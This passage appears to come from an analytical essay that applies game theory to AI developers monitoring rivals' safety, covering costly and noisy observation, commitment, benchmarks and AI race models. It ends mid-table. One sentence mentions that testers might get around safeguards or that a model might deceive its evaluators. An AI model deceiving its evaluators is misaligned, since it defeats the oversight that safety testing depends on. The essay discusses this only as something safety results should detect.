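Halving availability has the same effect on the watched firm's safety as doubling the cost of a look. A perfect look at a cost of 0.4 would also make the firm safe 80 percent of the time. But low availability can make looking ineffective, which a high cost can't. If *a* is below one third, even a firm that looks every time sees its rival too rarely to deter it. At *a* = 0.3, the watched firm gets 4 by being safe and at least 4.1 by being unsafe, so it is unsafe whatever a look costs. The suspicious equilibrium requires the watched firm to expect to be seen half the time, so it disappears once *a* falls below one half. If *a*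 is between one third and one half, the suspicious equilibrium can be replaced by one in which the watching firm always looks and the watched firm is safe two times in three.

A firm can overcome the limit by trying again, provided that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. With *a* = 0.3, two attempts give a 51 percent chance of at least one success. If each attempt costs 0.1, the trusting equilibrium returns, with the watched firm safe 83 percent of the time. The watching firm could, for example, always try once and retry after about one failure in six. Retrying doesn't help if the rival refused the first request as a matter of policy.

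A leak from a worried employee can expose a rival's carelessness but never confirm its care. Such a channel supports the trusting equilibrium just as well as a full inspection with the same success rate. But it would be useless to a suspicious firm, which needs proof of care, such as a convincing certificate.

### Looks that are sometimes wrong

Now suppose monitoring a rival always produces a signal that is correct with probability *k*, the *signal accuracy*. At *k* = 0.5, the signal is no more informative than a coin toss.

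A trusting firm that looks and follows the signal gains 2 when the signal correctly shows that a rival is unsafe. It loses 1 when the signal wrongly shows a safe rival as unsafe, because it then acts unsafely and gets 3 instead of 4. If the signal is right with probability *k* and the rival is safe with probability *p*, looking is worth 2*k*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *k*)*p* before its cost. For a firm that would otherwise be unsafe, looking is worth *kp* − 2(1 − *k*)(1 − *p*). The smaller of these two values is greatest at *p* = 2/3, where both equal (2/3)(2*k* − 1). This is the new cost threshold, about 0.53 for a signal that is right 90 percent of the time.

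Setting the trusting firm's value equal to *c* gives *p* = (2*k* − *c*)/(1 + *k*). Being safe no longer guarantees the watched firm a payoff of 4, because if its rival looks and gets a false alarm, the watched firm ends up as the only safe one and gets 0. Its average payoff is 4 − 4*m*(1 − *k*) if it is safe and 5 − 3*mk* if it is unsafe, and these are equal when *m* = 1/(7*k* − 4).

That monitoring rate reaches 100 percent when *k* is 5/7, or about 71 percent. With a less accurate signal, neither the trusting nor the suspicious equilibrium is possible. More monitoring would not help, because false alarms would hurt careful firms almost as much as monitoring hurt careless ones.

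The table compares trusting equilibria at a monitoring cost of 0.2.

| | Perfect look | Half of looks fail | 90% accurate | 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched firm is safe | 90% | 80% | 84% | 74% |
| Watching firm looks | 33% | 67% | 43% | 80% |
| Both safe | 90% | 80% | 81% | 59% |
| Watched firm's payoff | 4 | 4 | 3.83 | 3.2 |
| Watching firm's payoff | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.37 | 2.97 |

A signal that is right 75 percent of the time is equivalent to one that gives the truth half the time and the result of a coin toss the other half. It differs from a look that fails half the time only in that the firm can't tell when it has received a coin toss. This difference alone reduces the share of cases in which both firms are safe from 80 percent to 59 percent. An auditor who couldn't establish anything would therefore do much less damage by admitting it than by guessing.

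When monitoring can give wrong results, lowering its cost improves the rival's safety only up to a point. With accurate monitoring, the share of the time that the rival is careful approaches 100 percent as the cost approaches zero, even if many checks return no signal. With a signal that is 90 percent accurate, that share levels off at about 95 percent. If the rival were careful more often than that, most alarms would be false, and the monitoring firm would do better to ignore them.

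False alarms do more harm than missed carelessness in this game. If a look misses one careless firm in ten but never flags a safe one, the watched firm is safe 89 percent of the time. If a look catches every careless firm but wrongly flags one safe firm in ten, it is safe 86 percent of the time. False alarms also give the watched firm a reason to want better monitoring, because its payoff is 0.17 lower with a 90 percent accurate signal than with a perfect one.

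Several checks that are too inaccurate to use alone can be usable together if their errors are independent. If three such checks are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority verdict is right 78 percent of the time, above the 71 percent minimum for a usable check. Three checks that rely on the same misleading document are no more accurate than one.

### Reports that several firms share

If several firms watch the same rival, each would rather another firm paid for the monitoring. Suppose *n* firms decide at the same time whether to buy a perfectly accurate report, and all of them see any report that one buys. Suppose also, for now, that the rival is safe with probability 0.75 and a report costs 0.2. The report is then worth 0.5 to each firm, so a firm on its own would always buy it.

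In a group, a firm gains by paying to look only if no other firm does. If all the firms pay with the same probability, each is indifferent between paying and not paying when the chance that no other firm pays is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. With two firms, each therefore declines to pay with probability 0.4, and the chance that at least one looks is 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent. For *n* firms, that chance is 1 − 0.4^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

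| Watching firms | Each firm pays | Anyone looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 68% |

With very many firms, the chance that anyone looks falls towards 60 percent. This is a version of the volunteer's dilemma, a game where one volunteer is enough to provide a good for everyone. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) found that the equilibrium in which players randomise yields very low payoffs. Here each firm expects to gain 0.3, the same as if it always bought the report itself. If five firms split the cost of a single report, each would gain 0.46.

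The firms could also appoint one firm to pay every time. This is also an equilibrium, because the appointed firm knows that nobody else will pay, but the firms first have to agree on which one it is. Diekmann concluded that what a rational player should do has a definite answer only if the players can talk freely.

Experiments support only half of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, while the theory predicted it would rise. They could explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices, since a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who volunteers by chance. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), which treats gathering information as a similar problem, reports the same pattern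 across the experimental literature. The fall from 84 to 68 percent is therefore doubtful as a forecast, but the fall in each firm's willingness to pay is better supported.

The calculation also leaves out the watched firm's response. Suppose its payoffs depend on what the watching firms do as a group, and the watching firms are all safe unless a report shows the watched firm is unsafe. The chance that anyone looks must then return to one third, however many firms are watching, to keep the watched firm indifferent between being safe and unsafe. Free riding instead makes the watched firm safe less often. At a monitoring cost of 0.2, it is safe 90 percent of the time with one watching firm, 88 percent with two, 86 percent with five and never less than 85 percent. With these payoffs, sharing reports reduces safety only modestly, and the watching firms spend less on monitoring in total.

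A watched firm may also change what it publishes. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) studies a sender who pays to release public evidence and an audience that can then pay to check the truth. If audience members share what they find, each checks less. When checking is already common, wider sharing can leave the audience with less information overall, although everyone is better off because they spend less and use each other's findings.

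Lukyanov and Safaryan's model also shows that lowering the cost of checking can leave people less informed. In one example that meets the model's conditions, the true state is good with probability 0.3, and the audience's checking costs, which vary from person to person, fall by a quarter. The sender responds by publishing nothing. People then check 60 percent of the time instead of 45, but they end up certain of the truth only 60 percent of the time instead of 85. This happens only when public evidence is fairly costly for the sender. A developer that finds a detailed safety report burdensome might likewise drop it once rivals could easily investigate for themselves.

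### When safety is a matter of degree

All of these versions assume *binary information*, meaning that a rival is either safe or unsafe and monitoring reveals which. In practice, firms can invest more or less in safety. If safety were scored from 0 to 10 and rivals could learn only whether a firm had reached 6, a firm at 9 would look the same as a firm at 6 despite having spent more. No firm would therefore choose 9 just to look safer to its rivals.

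Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, shows this for people or firms whose reward depends on the quality that others infer from their rating. Among quality levels with the same rating, they only ever choose the lowest, so under a pass/fail test everyone either just meets the standard or gives up. Rivals can infer from a pass that the firm is at 6, so in equilibrium the crude signal hides nothing from them. But some firms would have provided more safety if anyone could have seen it. The argument assumes that a firm controls its quality exactly, and it fails if the same effort can produce different levels of quality.

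A pass/fail test can also raise safety. A firm that would settle for a safety level of 5 if rivals could see its exact level might raise it to a pass mark of 6 to avoid being grouped with firms that fail. In Xiao's model, a well-chosen pass/fail test produces the highest average quality of any rating scheme if high-ability participants are more common than low-ability ones. If low-ability participants are more common, a demanding pass mark makes too many participants give up. The effect of a pass/fail test on AI safety would then depend partly on whether most developers were able to pass it.

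Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, find something similar when one firm moves first and its rival sees only which category the move falls into. In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce. The leader would produce 5/11 if its rival saw nothing and 1 if its rival saw the exact amount. If the rival learns only whether output is at least 3/2, the leader produces exactly 3/2, more than in either other case. The rival cuts back when it sees output in the upper category, and within that category the leader prefers to produce as little as possible.

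If each category covers a single unbroken range of levels, the leader does at least as well as in its worst outcome without observation. Bizzotto and colleagues show that it can do worse than that if a category combines very low levels with high ones. A report of "no known safety failures" is such a category, since it fits both a developer with excellent controls and one that has never looked for failures.

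Errors in the test change the level of risk a firm aims for. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which models the certification of AI agents, considers a certifier that measures risk with some error and requires a minimum probability of passing. The more confidence the certifier requires, the further below the official limit an agent has to aim. If the errors followed a bell curve and the certifier required 95 percent confidence, this margin would be about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the errors. Some unsafe agents would still pass, so the paper calls for monitoring, liability and rules for suspension after certification.

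Safety also has several parts, such as testing a model, protecting it from theft and controlling who can use it. If an unsafe firm neglects just one of *N* parts and a look covers one part at random, the look exposes the firm with probability 1/*N*. For a trusting firm this is the same as an availability of 1/*N*, so the equilibrium holds only if *N* is three or less or a look covers more parts. If the watched firm knows in advance which part its rival will check, it can neglect another and never be caught.

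Existing safety tests give a watching firm limited help with these problems. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. They found that 79 percent reduced safety to pass/fail rates and 81 percent covered only risks that their designers had specified in advance. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they did so.

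A pass rate also doesn't measure how often a problem comes up. In data that Yu and colleagues use, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 98 percent of test requests about self-harm and 85 percent of those for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were more than a hundred times as common in real conversations. Multiplying how common each type of request was by the share the model didn't refuse gives about one unrefused self-harm request in every 100,000 queries and about 900 for sexual content, though these rates don't measure how much harm an answer would do.

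*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that different benchmarks produce contradictory rankings. A firm that wants to know which of two rivals is more careful might therefore get opposite results from two reputable tests, and each rival would publish the result that favours it.

A report that omits some details may work better than a complete one. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2020) studies ratings of people whose effort is hidden and who can improve their results through window dressing. When effort mainly reduces the risk of extreme outcomes, the best ratings group the good results together and distinguish carefully among the bad ones, which discourages negligence. Much safety work mainly reduces this kind of risk, so a useful report on a rival might give few details about the tests the rival passed comfortably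 and many about its near misses.

### Buying as much precision as the firm wants

So far the watching firm has chosen only whether to take a look of fixed quality. It could instead choose how much to find out, for example by paying for two days of an expert's time or for two months. In Jeong (2025), *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, firms can choose any signal, and signals that remove more uncertainty cost more. The cost is *λI*, where *λ* is the price of a unit of information and *I* is the signal's *mutual information*, the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty.

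Jeong gives the example of a firm that thinks good and bad market conditions are equally likely. A signal that is right 60 percent of the time contains 0.020 units of information, one that is right 80 percent of the time contains 0.193, and one that is always right contains 0.693. Raising accuracy from 60 to 80 percent therefore takes almost nine times as much information as raising it from 50 to 60 percent.

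Firms in Jeong's model learn about their own profits rather than a rival's choice, but the same cost formula works in the safety game. The watching firm's best plan makes it more likely to be safe when its rival is safe, but it doesn't match its rival every time. Its odds of being safe are its average odds multiplied by *e*^(1/*λ*) if the rival is safe and divided by *e*^(2/*λ*) if the rival is unsafe, where 1 and 2 are its gains from matching a safe rival and an unsafe rival. The watched firm must again be indifferent, which requires 4*s* = 2 + 3*u*, where *s* and *u* are the probabilities that the watching firm is safe when its rival is safe and unsafe. Solving these conditions gives this version of the trusting equilibrium.

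| Price of information (*λ*) | Watched firm safe | Watching firm safe if rival is safe | Watching firm safe if rival is unsafe | Information bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 99.9% | 67% | 0.028 |
| 1 | 87% | 97% | 63% | 0.064 |
| 1.5 | 77% | 89% | 52% | 0.067 |

As the cost of information approaches zero, these figures approach those of the basic game with a near-zero monitoring cost. When the cost exceeds about 1.68, no equilibrium includes monitoring.

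The watching firm buys more information when the price is higher, because expensive information makes the watched firm less reliable, which leaves more to find out. In the basic game, the monitoring rate didn't depend on the price, so if monitoring fell after the price did, that would be some evidence that firms can adjust how deeply they investigate. The drop would also be good news, since the rival would have become more careful.

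Flexible information also weakens the criticism of yes-or-no signals. Jeong uses the result that a firm never buys a signal with more possible values than it has actions, because the extra detail would cost money without changing what the firm does. A firm that can only be safe or unsafe therefore wants a yes-or-no answer, provided it can choose the question and decide which mistakes to tolerate. Binary information becomes a handicap when somebody else has set the threshold, or when the firm has more than two possible responses, such as delaying a release by a week, a month or a year.

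The numbers in the table depend on the mutual-information formula, which nobody has tested on AI companies. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) works out which outcomes are possible when players can choose their information flexibly, without assuming a particular cost formula. It finds that costly information of this kind reduces welfare compared with information players have from the start. In a race, gathering information also takes time. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022), players who stop to learn about an uncertain project risk being overtaken, and they may act without learning anything even when the information itself is free.

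### What data would reveal the cost

Jeong applies the framework to US airlines' decisions about which routes to serve, using 2010 data on 7,882 routes. The model in which airlines pay for information fits these decisions better than one in which they know their own profits from the start. Low-cost carriers acquired on average 0.036 units of information per route, compared with 0.054 for other airlines.

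These estimates rely on many separate markets and on a variable that changes one firm's payoffs without directly affecting the other's. For each airline, Jeong uses the share of routes from a market's two endpoint airports that the airline already serves. If a change in one airline's share alters its chance of entering, the other airline's reaction shows how much its rival's choice matters to it.

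Even with all these data, Jeong sets the price of information to 1 instead of estimating it, because multiplying the price and every payoff by the same number leaves each firm's choices unchanged. The results therefore show how much information each group bought, but not what it paid.

Estimating the cost of monitoring AI rivals would be harder still. There are only a few leading developers, and their decisions affect one another, so a researcher couldn't treat them as thousands of independent markets. A study might instead treat each model release as an observation, with records of the safety work behind it and what rivals knew at the time. It would need something that changed only one developer's incentives, such as a lawsuit or a company-specific regulation. It would also need either at least one payoff measured in money, to set the scale, or outside auditors' invoices and a measure of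 how often the auditors were right.

If every look has the same fixed price, as in the basic game, that price affects how often the watched firm is careless, not how often its rival looks, so counting investigations wouldn't be enough to estimate it. Suppose later audits found that a developer had neglected safety in 10 percent of its releases, and that its rival would have saved $20 million each time by finding out and responding. If the two were in the trusting equilibrium with perfect looks, a look would have to cost the rival 10 percent of $20 million, or $2 million.

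## What economics found about first movers who are costly to observe

The safety game is a leader-follower game, a type that goes back to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In 1934, he showed that a firm can raise its profit by fixing a large output before its rival chooses, because the rival then produces less. The firm gains only if the rival sees that output. Economists call this gain the *value of commitment*. It is the first mover's payoff when the second mover sees its choice, minus its payoff when the second mover does not. In the safety game it is 2, because the watched firm gets 4 if its rival always sees its choice for free and 2 if its rival never does.

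Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer use a small version of Stackelberg's game. The leader moves first and produces either its usual output or a large one. The follower moves second and produces either its usual output or a small one. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower's output usual | Follower's output small |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's output usual | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader's output large | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

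If the follower can't see the leader's choice, both firms produce the usual output and each get 6. If the follower can see it, the leader chooses the large output, the follower cuts back to limit its losses, and the leader gets 7, so the value of commitment is 1. The follower drops from 6 to 2, so it would be better off if everyone knew it couldn't look. In the safety game, by contrast, both firms gain when the first mover's choice is visible.

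### Reports that are occasionally wrong

Bagwell (1995) showed in *Commitment and observability in games* that if a follower sees the leader's choice with even a tiny error rate, the leader loses its advantage, as long as neither firm randomises.

Suppose the follower sees a report on the leader's output that is right 99 percent of the time. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one in which both firms expect the usual output, and the leader gets 6, as if the follower had seen nothing. Neither firm wants to change from that outcome. The large output isn't an equilibrium, because if both firms expected it, the follower would already be certain what the leader did. It would treat a report of the usual output as an error and produce little whatever the report showed, so the leader could switch to its usual output and get 10 instead of 7.

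The argument works only if every report is possible after every choice by the leader. A follower couldn't dismiss evidence that would exist only if the leader had departed from what everyone expected. For an AI developer, a genuine internal order to skip safety tests might be such evidence.

The leader can keep most of its advantage if both players randomise. With the same 99 percent accurate report, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses the large output 99.5 percent of the time. A report of the usual output is then true one time in three, which is just often enough to make the follower indifferent between acting on it and ignoring it. The follower acts on such reports about three quarters of the time, and the leader gets 6.98, almost the full 7. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens proved in 1997 that every two-player game of this type has an equilibrium that approaches the error-free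 result as the errors disappear.

The guarantee is weaker with more players. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that small observation errors always leave at least one of the error-free outcomes approximately intact, if the payoffs contain no coincidental ties. There may be several error-free outcomes, and the one that survives need not be the one a particular leader wants.

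### Looks that cost money

Vardy kept observation perfect but made the follower pay for it. If the players don't randomise, the value of commitment again disappears, however small the fee. A follower that is sure what it will see won't pay to see it, which is also why constant monitoring is ruled out in the safety game.

As with errors, some equilibria in which the players randomise are better for the leader. If a look costs 0.2 in the output game, the leader can choose the large output 90 percent of the time and get the full 7, while the follower looks three quarters of the time and otherwise produces little. In another equilibrium, the leader chooses the large output only 20 percent of the time and gets 6. The first corresponds to the trusting equilibrium of the safety game and the second to the suspicious one.

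Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also study a version in which chance decides whether the follower sees the leader's output. If the probability that it does is above three quarters, the leader always chooses the large output and keeps its advantage without any randomising. The follower still learns nothing it didn't expect, but it can't decline to look, so the leader knows that the follower would probably see a change in output. Automatic observation can therefore influence a leader even when nobody would pay for it.

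### When the first mover chooses how hard to race

In the output game where the follower can pay to see the leader's move, the leader keeps its advantage by randomising between two options. Morgan and Várdy study contests in which each player can choose any level of effort, and more effort raises the chance of winning a prize. In these contests, a fee for observing the leader, however small, removes all the value of commitment, even if the leader randomises.

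For example, suppose a laboratory's chance of winning an AI race is its share of total racing effort, and each unit of effort costs 1. Winning is worth 72 to the underdog and 144 to the favourite. The underdog moves first.

| | Favourite sees the underdog's effort for free | Favourite must pay any fee to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Underdog's effort | 9 | 16 |
| Favourite's effort | 27 | 32 |
| Underdog's payoff | 9 | 8 |
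| Favourite's payoff | 81 | 64 |

When the underdog laboratory moves first and the favourite can see its effort, the underdog holds back, the favourite eases off in response, and both do better. If effort spent on racing is effort not spent on safety, the underdog's visible restraint is a simple model of a useful safety commitment. If the favourite must pay a fee to see the underdog's effort, both laboratories race exactly as hard as if they had chosen at the same time.

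Each extra unit of effort adds less to a laboratory's chance of winning than the one before. The underdog therefore has a single best level of effort, whatever it believes about being watched, and has no reason to randomise. The favourite can work out that level for itself, so it never spends resources on observing the underdog, and the underdog loses its reason to hold back.

Morgan and Várdy get the same result when the players choose when to move. Each can see for free whether its rival has already acted, but must pay to learn how much effort the rival made. They compare this to lobbying, where a group may easily see that a rival is active but not how much it is doing. AI developers may be in a similar position if they know that a competitor has a safety team but not what resources it gets.

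The loss of commitment can be good for safety. If the favourite in this example moved first and the underdog could see its effort for free, the favourite would raise its effort from 32 to 72 and the underdog would give up. Total racing effort would rise from 48 to 72. A fee for observing would prevent this, because the favourite could no longer scare off its rival. If the underdog moved first instead, free observation would slow the race.

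### What this does to the safe-or-unsafe game

*The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) extends the result to many standard games. When followers face a small cost to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if they couldn't observe it. This holds for Stackelberg's output game when firms can choose any output, and for price competition between firms with different products.

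This is a serious problem for the trusting equilibrium, because real developers can choose many levels of safety between "safe" and "unsafe". For example, suppose the watched firm chooses safety level *s* and the watching firm chooses *t*. The watched firm's payoff is *t* + *s* − *s*²/2, so it benefits from its rival's care, and each increase in its own care burdens it more than the last. The watching firm's payoff is *s* − (*t* − *s*)²/2, so it benefits from its rival's care and wants to match it.

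The watched firm chooses a safety level of 1 if its rival never looks and 2 if its rival always sees its choice for free. Both firms are better off in the second case. If the rival looks with probability *m*, the watched firm's best level is 1 + *m*. But the rival can calculate that level without looking, so it won't pay to look, and *m* falls to zero and the safety level returns to 1.

If the firms can choose only 1 or 2 and a look costs 0.05, paid monitoring can again be part of an equilibrium. The watching firm looks half the time and otherwise chooses 2 without looking, and the watched firm chooses 2 in 90 percent of cases. The watched firm gets an average payoff of 2 from either level. If it could also choose 1.5, and the watching firm matched that level whenever it looked, it would get 2.125. It would then no longer be willing to switch between 1 and 2, so the equilibrium would break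 down.

A few intermediate levels make monitoring worth much less, though they don't end it. The watched firm will randomise only between neighbouring levels, so monitoring can reveal only a small difference. If the levels are *d* apart, the cost threshold in this example is *d*²/4, which is 0.25 for steps of 1, about 0.06 for steps of 0.5, and 0.0025 for steps of 0.1. Paid monitoring therefore seems more plausible for decisions that come in large steps, such as whether to delay a release until an outside audit is finished, than for the exact share of computing power that goes to safety.

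### Seeing a budget and seeing results

Paying to observe the leader can still be worthwhile if it reveals something the leader couldn't fully control. Morgan and Várdy compare their contests, in which the follower can pay to see the leader's effort, with tournaments, in which it can pay to see the leader's output (effort plus luck). A long jumper, for example, sees how far a rival jumped but not how hard the rival tried.

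This difference hardly matters when observation is free, but it decides the result when observation costs money. A follower that correctly predicts the leader's effort still doesn't know how lucky the leader was, and its own best effort depends on that luck. The follower therefore always pays to observe the leader's output when the fee is low enough. The leader knows that the follower will see extra effort reflected in the output, so it keeps the full value of commitment, and neither player has to randomise.

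Morgan and Várdy don't discuss AI, but their theory suggests that selling rivals a view of a developer's safety results may be better than selling them a view of its safety budget. A competitor may be able to predict roughly what a developer spends on safety, but it is less able to predict whether the spending worked, for example whether testers found a way around the safeguards or the model deceived its evaluators.

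In the smooth safety example, suppose the watched firm's actual safety equals its chosen level plus a random term with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the watching firm wants to match the actual level. Looking at the result is then worth half the variance, or 0.125, while looking at the budget is still worth nothing. If the fee for looking at the result is below 0.125, the watching firm always looks, and the watched firm chooses a safety level of 2 instead of 1.

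Luck in the results gives the watching firm something to learn, but errors in the report make what it learns less reliable, and in Bagwell's game they give it a reason to ignore the report. A noisy safety benchmark adds reporting errors, so it is a poor substitute for evidence of how a system actually behaved.

The follower also has to care about results rather than effort. This condition seems to hold for a developer that worries about a shared catastrophe, since a rival's well-funded but ineffective safety programme doesn't protect it. A developer that mainly fears falling behind wants to know how much speed its rival has given up, and the rival's safety budget is more informative about that than the programme's results.

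### First movers who are hard to predict

Morgan and Vardy find that the value of commitment returns if players are not fully rational. One way to model this is *quantal-response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in the 1990s. Players sometimes choose a worse option by mistake, but the worse the option, the less often they choose it. Each player takes the others' mistakes into account.

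A leader that makes mistakes is not perfectly predictable, so looking at its choice has some value. In the most common version of the model, the watched firm's choices in the smooth safety example form a bell curve around its best level, 1 + *m*. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a look is again worth 0.125. If the fee were lower than that, the watching firm would always look, and the watched firm's average safety level would be 2.

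Private information can also preserve the value of commitment. Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that if the leader knows something about its own situation that the follower doesn't, small errors in observation no longer destroy that value, except possibly over a range where leaders in different situations act alike. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that the same should hold when observation costs money. An AI developer's private information might be how much a month's delay would cost it. Rivals that don't know this can't calculate its safety level exactly, even if they understand its incentives in general.

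These replies show that a look is usually worth something, which is enough to answer a theorem about arbitrarily small fees, but they don't show that it is worth more than a real investigation costs. In the smooth example, if the watched firm's safety level had a standard deviation of only 0.1, a look would be worth 0.005. A rival with a good idea of how a developer behaves would rarely pay for a look worth so little.

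Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* models a contest in which the follower chooses how accurately it observes the leader's effort, and perfect accuracy is prohibitively expensive. If the leader is the favourite and the first increments of precision cost little enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader randomises between two levels of effort and the follower buys an imperfect signal. In that equilibrium, the leader does better than it would if the follower could observe its effort for free.

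The leader randomizes between the effort it would choose under free observation and a slightly higher one. The follower can't be sure which it faces, so it expects somewhat more effort on average, and an underdog makes less effort when it expects more from the favourite. Pelosse concludes that the earlier negative result depends on treating observation as all or nothing.

That conclusion also depends on some unusual assumptions. The leader can let a randomising device run by a trustworthy party choose between two effort levels, and when it does, the follower only receives signals that match one of those levels. A leader that set its own effort might be tempted to choose a level in between, as in Morgan and Várdy's contest. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent might be an outside body that drew lots to decide which models got the most thorough testing. But in the contest with the randomising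 device, the favourite uses its unpredictability to discourage a rival while racing slightly harder, so the result doesn't show whether such a lottery would improve safety.

### What people do in the laboratory

*An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Várdy, 2004) tested paid observation directly. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders kept their advantage when the fee for observing them was low and lost it when the fee was high. This counts against the prediction that any fee destroys the value of commitment. It fits the equilibrium in which players randomise, which exists only below a certain fee, but it would also fit players who looked out of habit or curiosity when the fee was low.

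Experiments with unreliable reports gave similar results. In *Perfect versus Imperfect Observability*, Huck and Müller (2000) ran four versions of a game like Bagwell's, varying the quality of the signal, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, followers tended to ignore small error rates and respond as if the report were true. Leaders took advantage of this by often choosing the large output.

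These players had only two options each, and the leader's advantage is less secure when players have more. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010) reviews experiments on leaders and followers. Stackelberg's prediction was nearly perfect with two options and a noisy signal. In a version with 20 options each, results largely resembled those of standard output experiments, where the prediction does poorly even though followers see the leader's output perfectly and for free.

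In one of those standard experiments, with 134 students, theory predicted that leaders would produce 12 units and followers 6, compared with 8 each if they chose at the same time. When players met a new partner each round, leaders mostly produced less than predicted and followers more. The poor result with 20 options is therefore weak evidence that noise or fees destroy commitment, because leaders lacked much of their predicted advantage even without noise or fees.

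Price competition may be a better guide to safety. A firm that raises its price gives its rival a reason to do the same, much as a careful developer gives its rival a reason to be careful in an assurance game. Hildenbrand reviews an experiment with 120 students in which theory predicted a price of 6 for leaders and 5 for followers, compared with 4 each if they chose at the same time. When players changed partners each round, median prices in the last five rounds matched the prediction. This suggests that people follow a leader more readily when both gain from it. Observation was free, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fee would have changed the result.

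People may also look at a first mover's choice more than they should. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2007), 254 participants bargained in pairs over 100 points for 15 rounds. One player demanded a share, and then the other did. If the two demands added up to more than 100, both got nothing. In most treatments, the second player could choose whether to see the first demand, at no cost.

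When the first player knew in advance that the second would look at the demand, theory predicted that the first would demand nearly everything, because the second would accept whatever was left. A second player who visibly refused to look could expect half. Participants eventually learned to refuse, but much more slowly than they learned to look in the treatments where looking was best. Poulsen concludes that they came to the experiment believing that information is good. If AI developers held a similar belief, they would monitor each other more often than theory predicts, at least while monitoring was cheap.

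### How closely AI developers fit these models

The negative results assume that the follower knows the leader's payoffs well enough to predict its choice. AI developers don't know each other's payoffs that well, because they disagree about how dangerous their systems are and much of what determines a developer's safety effort is private. This is the strongest reason to expect that developers would still pay for some monitoring.

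The smooth-choice results are more likely to apply to decisions about staff, computing power and testing time, which can vary by small amounts, than to the decision to release or withhold a model, which is closer to a choice between two options. The results also assume that each further unit of effort brings less benefit than the last. That may not hold in an AI race if a small lead is enough to win nearly everything, because a developer might then find two very different levels of effort equally attractive and be willing to randomise between them.

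The assumption that the leader makes one irreversible choice fits AI developers less well. A developer can reduce its safety effort after a rival has looked, which weakens the value of commitment even when observation is free. The rival can also respond only to results that appear before it acts. Test failures and near misses can appear in time, but the most important result, whether a system eventually causes a catastrophe, usually can't.

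In these models, the follower sees the first mover's action only if it chooses to pay to observe it. Regular public reporting would remove that choice, and with it the main argument that commitment is fragile.

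## Models in which firms learn each other's capability for free

If developers had to publish regular reports, each would learn about its rivals without paying. Several models examine whether such free information would make the race safer, which is a separate question from whether a firm would buy it. However, players in these models learn how capable their rivals are, not how careful they are.

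### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the earliest of these models. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

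A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, teams usually differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners rarely changes who wins. If µ is small, almost any team can take the lead by cutting corners.

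Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's.

When every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. To overtake, it would have to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would be no higher than that. It therefore stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, so *s* can be no more than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while staying ahead, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

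For example, suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of 1 and 0.6. The leader's safety is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20 percent. The second team could overtake only with a safety level below 0.4, which would give it a lower expected payoff than the 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 it gets from letting the leader win. If the second team's capability were 0.95, the leader's safety would fall to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the risk of disaster would be 90 percent.

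When enmity is lower, a team with the same lead chooses more safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits. If the firms pledged half of the prize to causes they valued as much as winning it themselves, their effective enmity would halve. The team with a lead of 0.05 would then raise its safety from 0.1 to 0.2.

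### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams, using the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
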